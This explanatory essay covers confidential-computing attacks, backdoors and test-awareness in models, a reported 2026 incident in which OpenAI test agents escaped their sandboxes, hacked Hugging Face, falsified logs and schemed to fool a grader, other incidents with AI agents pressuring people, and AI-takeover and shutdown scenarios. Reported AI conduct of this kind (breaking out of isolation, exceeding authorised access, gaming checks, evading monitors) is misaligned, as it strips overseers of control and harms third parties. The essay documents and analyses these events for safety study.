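Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can understand it. Unlike homomorphic encryption, it lets the host read the program's answers without decrypting them. Ideally, the host would learn nothing more from the scrambled code than it could from choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program.

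A simplified version of the argument uses two programs. Lock contains two long secret numbers. If it receives the first, it returns the second, and otherwise it returns 0. Tester takes another program and runs it on Lock's first number. If that program returns Lock's second number, Tester prints both secrets.

If Lock and Tester are both in sealed boxes, a stranger learns nothing useful, because the secrets are too hard to guess and a sealed box gives the stranger no code to enter into Tester. But a stranger who has Lock's scrambled code can enter that code into Tester. Scrambling doesn't change what Lock does, so Tester prints the secrets however good the scrambling is.

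Lock and Tester are contrived, and the proof doesn't rule out hiding the secrets of more ordinary programs. Websites already do this with passwords by storing a scrambled version of each one. The site can use the scrambled version to check login attempts, but a thief who steals it still has to guess the password.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this, assuming that certain well-studied problems are hard. In theory, a carefully designed program could then contain and use a key that the host can't extract, but known methods are far too slow to be practical. Even perfect scrambling wouldn't hide the bicycle seller's price limit, because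 the host could still find it by making offers to scrambled copies of the agent.

### Hardware that shuts out its owner

Chip makers offer a more practical way to give a guest some private state. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two systems for cloud servers, encrypt a guest's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the host's software should be able to read only scrambled data. Intel's older SGX protects parts of individual programs, and each protected area is called an enclave. TDX will replace SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

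Before sending any secrets, the customer needs evidence that the protection is on. The processor provides this in an attestation, a signed statement about which program is running on it. The processor computes a fingerprint of the guest's code at launch and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The customer checks the fingerprint and the signature. The chip maker acts as the independent second party that a guest otherwise lacks.

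In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke this protection with cheap equipment. Each attack in the table uses an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. Today's cloud servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

| Attack | Memory | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Extracts data from protected servers |
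| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | $1,000 | Extracts keys and fakes attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Alters protected memory and forges attestation on Intel TDX |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. TEE.fail monitors the traffic between processor and memory on Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads unprotected on Nvidia chips that are supposed to protect them. The researchers who discovered TEE.fail told The Hacker News (2025) that they could read customers' data and return wrong results "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process." A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the attack time at 15 minutes.

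DDRop is in effect a small-scale rewind. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. When the processor writes something new, the interposer makes the memory silently discard it. The old contents remain and still decrypt correctly. The processor can't tell that they are out of date, because chip makers left out the check that would reveal this so that they could protect the large memories of cloud servers (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

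On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to access any part of the server's memory. In the default mode, they could switch a victim's virtual machine into a debugging state, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original data. The victim kept running with its attestation unchanged. They could also start their own virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite its fingerprint with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed the false fingerprint. A stricter mode of TDX would prevent the first attack but not the forged attestation.

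An attacker using DDRop needs to visit the server once, briefly, and can then do everything else in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install the device or someone could plant it while the server is in transit. The $159 is the cost of parts when buying enough for ten devices, and excludes labour and research.

The makers had already said, in reply to TEE.fail, that they didn't intend to defend against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

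Some newer attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can use software alone to interfere with the start-up of AMD's protection, then read and change a guest's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* extracts data from AMD-protected guests through traces they leave in the processor's cache, a small fast memory. AMD assigned this flaw an official vulnerability number. The TDXRay attack tracks which parts of memory an Intel-protected guest uses, which can reveal something about its work even though the contents stay encrypted. AMD classes the techniques as already known and out of scope for its own product (*TDXRay*).

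Attestation also does not show where a program is running. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a customer's connection to a compromised machine while the customer checks the attestation of a legitimate one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

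A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider still gets useful protection, because few attackers can get an interposer into a guarded data centre. A rogue AI that had taken over a server's software would face the same obstacle if it had nobody to open the case and knew no software attack. The protection is much weaker when the program's opponent owns the data centre, because the opponent can make as many attempts as it likes and the chip makers don't promise to stop it.

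### Hiding from the host altogether

A guest might be safer if its host didn't know it existed. King's hostile host could hide because it ran in a lower layer that the user's security software couldn't inspect. It is harder for a guest to hide, because the host allocates the memory and processor time the guest needs.

The program's best chance is to hide inside something its opponent wants to keep. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that whoever trains a machine learning model can plant a backdoor in it. The model behaves normally until it receives an input that carries a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody with realistic computing power can find the backdoor by testing inputs, and for some simple kinds of model, inspecting the entire model doesn't help either.

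So something hidden can go undetected even by a host with much more computing power, as long as it stays inactive. Once it acts, the host can notice the effects, pause everything and look for the cause. A cautious host may not need to find the cause, because it could delete the model and train a new one on data it trusts.

### AI models and their developers

Today's AI models run on computers that their developers control. A developer can read every number in a model, give it a false date and run thousands of copies of it.

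Understanding the guest is harder than controlling it. King and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between the raw memory available to the host and the files and messages the guest uses. Engineers can reconstruct an ordinary operating system's files because they know its data formats. Researchers so far understand only part of what the numbers in a large neural network mean, so developers also rely on watching how copies of the model behave in tests.

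A test puts a model in a fake environment, and models can sometimes tell. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is a perfect score, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so they have probably improved at this too.

A model that can recognise tests might behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it suspected a test. When the company's researchers suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This experiment requires a host's access to the model. The result suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the suspicion, although suppressing the patterns may have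 disturbed other parts of the model.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They can also make tests so common that even if a model recognises most of them, an opportunity to misbehave that looks real is still probably a test. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 opportunities are tests, and that the model recognises 90% of the tests but mistakes 10% of the real opportunities for tests. Then 99 tests and 9 real opportunities look real to it, so an opportunity that looks real has a 92% chance of being a test. If the model missed only one test in 1,000, that chance would fall to about 10%, and the tests would deter it much less.

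There are also inputs that developers can't fake. Alignment researchers discuss a hypothetical model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model could easily check the factors, but testers couldn't include them in a test without having them. A developer could run millions of tests without seeing this model misbehave.

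A model has much less evidence for checking what its developer tells it about the outside world. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A model may have read about this promise, but Anthropic chose its training data, and the model can't inspect the storage. If it looks the promise up online, the answer passes through software that Anthropic runs. An outside auditor's signature would help only if the model could reliably check it.

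The best evidence a model can get is probably the developer's reputation. Breaking a public promise would damage a company's reputation among people whose memories it can't edit. In 2025 the researcher Lukas Finnveden discussed reserving a phrase for statements that a developer promises are true. Models could learn to rely on the phrase if the developer never used it to deceive them, and outsiders could check the records of its use. A model would still have to trust that its information about this record was genuine.

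A developer's control is also only as good as the software that enforces it. In 2015 Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found a bug in the code that several popular hosts used to imitate a floppy disk drive. A guest could use the bug to break out of its virtual machine and run code on the host, even though hardly any guest still needed a floppy drive. AI models are now good enough at finding software bugs that developers can't assume they will find every such escape route before a model does.

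## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated computers. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took over part of OpenAI's own research network. In a technical report dated 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

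The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigate on its premises.

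Some of the exercises were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other came from this group. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so its agents rarely gave up and often looked for ways to cheat.

### Messages on a shared server

The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all installed software from the same server. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some were reaching the internet through the server, and on 26 June they gained administrator control of it.

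OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alarm went off. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. Responders discovered the break-in the next day. They rebuilt the server and blocked the route they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.

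The notes gave the agents a shared memory that survived resets of individual agents, and only the rebuild wiped it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the wipe as a side effect, since the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or its importance. The agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the new server went online, and they had a new message board later that day.

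### The break-in at Hugging Face

By METR's count, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without doing the exercises. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got them. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool it, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

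On 9 July the agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. The next day one of them found 14 Hugging Face access keys that people had left exposed online. Early on Saturday 11 July, the agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on it. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized," then added, "Yet goal solution."

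Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the attack because its AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals. On Monday 13 July, about two days after the first leak, the company locked the agents out and asked Modal to shut down their base there. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

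### Back inside OpenAI

OpenAI's tests were still running, and the agents regained administrator control of the software server on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to take over a cluster of research computers. A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC that day, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

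When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it didn't yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. It was asking, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some keys that OpenAI had found among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled the keys because its attacker had used them, and this is how OpenAI learned that its agents were the attacker. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

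### Incidents with Anthropic's models

The news led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April (quoted in Willison, 2026). Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed.

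Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, targeted real people during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and isn't sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

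The table compares how quickly each defender noticed.

| Agents' activity | Time until someone noticed | Evidence | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access at OpenAI, from 12 May | About two weeks, but OpenAI acted only after nearly eight | A team's observation, an alarm, then a crash | OpenAI rebuilt the server, for two days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | About two days | Linked security alerts | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
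| Renewed control of OpenAI's server, from 13 July | Six days | Unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Up to three months | A search of old records | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests |
| Actions against real people in AISI's test, from 25 July | Three days | Data leaving through an anonymity network | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alarm |

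### What the defenders had

The agents were faster than any human team. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the records in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own computers.

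The agents also outnumbered the people investigating them. METR's three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 of computing credits. METR caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

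The attack continued after the agents lost their leaders. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down but doesn't know what. The remaining agents carried on, and the theft of Hugging Face's code came almost a day later.

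The agents were wrong about the grader, and Hugging Face could see an attack but not who was behind it. OpenAI had the best information, because it had recorded the agents' reasoning, in which they discussed their plans openly, but it wasn't monitoring that reasoning closely enough during these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably favourable, since the company developed the monitoring after studying what had gone wrong.

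Hugging Face and OpenAI could stop the agents because they controlled the hardware, so neither company had to match the agents' hacking skill or work out their plans first. Hugging Face could cancel keys and rebuild its own servers, and it replaced about a third of its infrastructure, according to the security training organisation SANS. OpenAI operated the computers that ran the agents' AI models. The programs the agents had planted elsewhere depended on instructions from them, so stopping the tests cut off those instructions.

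Even so, OpenAI took a while to find everything it had to turn off. Responders disabled 311 message areas and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Where the accounts differ

Early news reports greatly understated the size of the attack, although Hugging Face had described a swarm in its first announcement. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described two agents. A month later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) called the attack much larger than previously believed. The accounts differ partly because of confusion between models and agents. Two models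 were involved, but each ran as many agents at once.

OpenAI's later report also moved the starting date back. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* put the escape between 11 and 13 July, but according to the report, agents were on the internet on 8 July and, before the rebuild, in May. The earlier date matters more than the number of agents because it shows that OpenAI had weeks of warning.

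When AI executives demanded more details in July, OpenAI answered that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published the report five weeks after the first announcement. In it, the company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also argued that the tests didn't reflect its products, whose safeguards would have flagged much of the agents' behaviour.

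Some disagreements remain in the detailed accounts:

- Fortune (2026) reported after a talk by OpenAI that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut them down. In OpenAI's written account, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board, and wiped it by accident.
- OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the grader, which fits better with their already having the flags.
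- OpenAI says that no attempt to falsify records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious tests.
- SANS relays a statement by Hugging Face that the agents took no user data, but OpenAI describes them downloading a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

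METR can't settle the question of the missed warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, excluded its own response from the scope and could remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI was paying it to do so.

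### Would the advantage last?

However clever the agents are, their operator can stop them if they run on machines it can turn off. But the operator has to notice that something is wrong, and OpenAI's agents made this fairly easy by crashing a server, leaving thousands of messages and writing out their plans. METR found that they intended to deceive the automatic grader but saw no sign in their reasoning that they intended to deceive people. More capable agents that intended to deceive people could keep their traffic low and reveal little in their reasoning.

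The agents could also target the means of shutting them down. By 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster and credentials belonging to the tool that was monitoring them. None of the accounts describes a model copying itself to outside computers. If a model did so, turning off OpenAI's own machines would not stop the copy, and governments might have to consider the emergency options that the research organisation RAND has studied. Hugging Face could still cancel keys and rebuild its servers, but only after finding the intrusion.

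OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a serious alarm that it is false. Such a rule would probably have stopped the test after the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents that act every few seconds can still do a lot in half an hour, so OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if no one responds.

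## Shutting down a superintelligent AI that has spread

OpenAI was able to stop its escaped agents in 2026 because the models behind them still ran on its own machines. A superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost every task, might copy itself to computers around the world. Some researchers think that people would then have no realistic way to stop it, and that building such an AI with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction.

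The best-known version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a short version. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, give a longer one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Taken together, they rely on six premises:

1. AI will keep improving after it reaches the human level.
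2. A superintelligence will pursue goals and look for ways around whatever blocks them.
3. Its goals will be wrong, because developers can reward good behaviour in training but can't choose what the AI ends up wanting.
4. Almost any goal gives it a reason to get rid of people, who could switch it off or build a rival, and who use land and energy that it could use itself.
5. If there is a conflict, the AI will win.
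6. People won't get a second try. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.

To support the first premise, MIRI points out that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, so an AI that could do everything a scientist does would probably do it much faster.

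The fifth premise is about whether a weaker side can resist. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the AI would win but don't claim to know how, just as a chess amateur can predict that an engine will win without foreseeing its moves. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have worked out what a gun does by looking at a Spanish ship.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all six together a 26% chance. Yudkowsky has warned against this way of arguing, because people tend to set each number too low and forget that a disaster could happen in other ways. But the calculation explains how someone can find every step plausible and still expect humanity to survive.

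*AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025, describes one way an AI could win with hardly any fighting. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty while it waits for people to trust it. It then covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. By the time anyone in the story has a reason to resist, the AI controls much of the economy. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens a critique of such forecasts with this passage from *AI 2027* (*Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, 2026).

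### Christiano's warning

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, described an AI that turns people against each other. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals."

If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the AI could keep ordinary people from knowing whether the trouble came from an AI, or from a government or technology company abusing one. For example, if the power failed in a city where officials had just ordered a data centre to close, the AI's allies could say that the government cut the power to silence its critics. Some people would believe them and might then defend the data centre in good faith.

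Human allies would also let an AI act in the physical world. They could rent servers under their own names or plug a machine back in after investigators had unplugged it. An AI could pay them, and many might not know who they were working for.

On a podcast a few days later, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. The 1/3 estimate is conditional on no slowdown and the 10% estimate isn't, so dividing the second by the first, which gives about 30%, doesn't give the chance that a superintelligence would take over.

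Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but was speaking as a private citizen. He changed his mind partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

Nobody can calculate such probabilities from past cases. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, as once calling a 10% risk of extinction within 20 years reasonable and another time putting the risk above 50%. In Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker calls numbers like these "moods with decimal points." Christiano's wording is suitably rough, though, and even a 1% risk of losing control of the world within a year would justify many precautions.

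### Finding every copy

Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies on computers around the world, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. On average, they would miss ten. To have even a 50% chance of finding all 1,000, they would need a 99.93% chance of finding each one.

Searching again helps a great deal if each search has a fresh 99% chance of finding whatever is left.

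| Searches | Copies left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

However, the table assumes that the remaining copies don't multiply between searches. If ten survivors double in number every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week.

Assuming that each copy is found or missed independently can also make the chance of finding all of them seem too low or too high. Identical copies may all be detectable in the same way, for example through the same unusual network traffic. If a detection method has a 99% chance of working on all of them and otherwise works on none, the chance of finding every copy is 99%. But some copies may be much better hidden than others. Suppose 990 copies run on ordinary rented servers, where a search always succeeds, and ten run on machines whose owners are protecting them. Investigators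 will find 99% of the copies, but repeating the same search will never find the other ten.

People may not have to find every copy of the AI to shut it down. A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and a large model needs expensive hardware to run. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes, so investigators could look for chips and electricity use instead of files. This would work best if governments already knew where the chips were. Otherwise the AI's computing could be hidden among the ordinary work that many companies do on the same hardware.

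Shutting down all the hardware at once would avoid the need to find every copy of the AI, but hospitals, banks and water companies depend on the same computers and networks, as would the officials coordinating the shutdown. If the AI can read the officials' messages, it may also learn of the plan before the technicians do. The first data centre to shut down would alert the copies in all the others.

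### Three emergency options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined three options that might have a worldwide effect and that the United States could perhaps carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI was spreading around the world, threatened an imminent catastrophe and could survive without human maintenance. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

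| Option | Reach | Side effects | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | About 150 for a tenth of the world's land | Ruined power grids, possible nuclear war | May not be viable |
| Internet shutdown | Much of the world's traffic, but not all | Severe disruption of finance, infrastructure and public safety | Might contain the AI but wouldn't remove it |
| Specialised AI tools | Potentially any computer the AI can reach | People could lose control of the tools | More likely to work than the others, but highly speculative |

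A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. A field that strong induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and can destroy the electronics connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside would pick up 50 volts. Large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off.

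The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Vermeer doesn't know how long that takes.

Long wires pick up more of the pulse, so the power grid might suffer more than the AI's computers. A blackout would hurt the AI too, but if it had shielded robots and backups, it might recover faster than people could. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. If people know where the AI's computers are, cutting the power there would be better.

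Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but the internet has no central off switch. One of the three methods Vermeer considers is to make the largest networks stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so that most data would no longer reach its destination. The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks at the same time, and most of them are probably abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

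The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be easier to attack. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the twelve are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep most names working for about a day. After that, most people would be cut off. But because the system is, as Vermeer puts it, "a solution to a human problem," the AI could carry on using the numerical addresses.

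Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. A satellite connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could send a one-terabyte model to a new computer in under five days and a short instruction to existing copies almost immediately. A partial shutdown would therefore slow the AI's spread much more than the coordination between its copies. People would still have to remove the existing copies, and organise this without the internet.

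The third option is to use other programs against the AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter might have more computing power, since its makers could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to break into one machine at a time.

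An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI may be too slow if it has to wait for human approval, but without that check it could become a second rogue AI. Its makers would have to trust a system about as capable as the one they were fighting, with little time to test it. Building a kill switch into the hunter is also risky, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to turn the hunter off.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with the AI tools, then restricting the internet, and using the nuclear explosions only as a last resort. He doubts that even this would be enough and concludes that prevention is essential. His conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread worldwide. Before then, the local measures he left out could still work.

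### Who is attacking?

All of these options assume that the government knows it is fighting an AI. In 2025 RAND tested how American officials might react before they knew this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players took the roles of senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

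At the start, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

In the first stage, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as one in the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous. A rogue AI might therefore gain more by planting false evidence against China than by launching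 another cyberattack.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players had trouble going into more detail. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable systems but didn't know which these were, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. In the second stage, their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the phones and networks they would need. In two runs, the players discussed whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines but couldn't agree.

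The exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the scenario and told the players that the AI had already spread. Each run lasted only two hours. But attribution has already been a problem in practice. In the 2026 incident, even OpenAI didn't realise at first that the attackers were its own agents.

### Is intelligence enough?

Pinker doubts that a superintelligence could do what these scenarios require. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026) because he considers formal debates a spectator sport. The two argued in writing instead.

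Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that keeps growing until it gives its owner unlimited power. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It also needs knowledge about the world that it can get only by observing and experimenting. An AI can't work out by thought alone how a new virus will behave in people, however clever it is.

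Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the argument needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, a later model will be smarter than GPT-6, and there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. Newer models are better than older ones at translating, writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in them. He also reminds Pinker that in 2022 Pinker guessed larger models would still fail at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two others, but GPT-4 had no trouble with them.

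Alexander has the better case on whether AI will keep improving, but this supports the first premise more than the fifth. An AI could be far better than people at every mental task and still have to wait weeks for a cell culture to grow. Christiano answers that a superintelligence would also be good at learning from experience in the real world. It could run many experiments at once and choose them better. Laboratories need supplies and staff, though, so people would have some chance of noticing the experiments.

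Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. Companies and governments usually take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and hospitals and electricity companies are especially slow because mistakes there can cause serious harm. An AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone put it in charge of important ones, and at each stage people could limit its access, monitor it and keep a way to shut it off.

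They might be right about most uses of AI, but an AI that seeks power may take it without permission. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of servers that nobody had assigned to them. An AI could also pass every test by behaving well until it had enough control, as in *AI 2027*.

The protection that slow adoption offers depends on how fast AI improves. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams points out that predictions of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast it will get there. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. If AI takes 30 years to go from helping with research to outclassing every human expert, people will have time to learn from smaller failures, but if it takes months, most institutions will barely have reacted.

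### Limits on prediction and physical action

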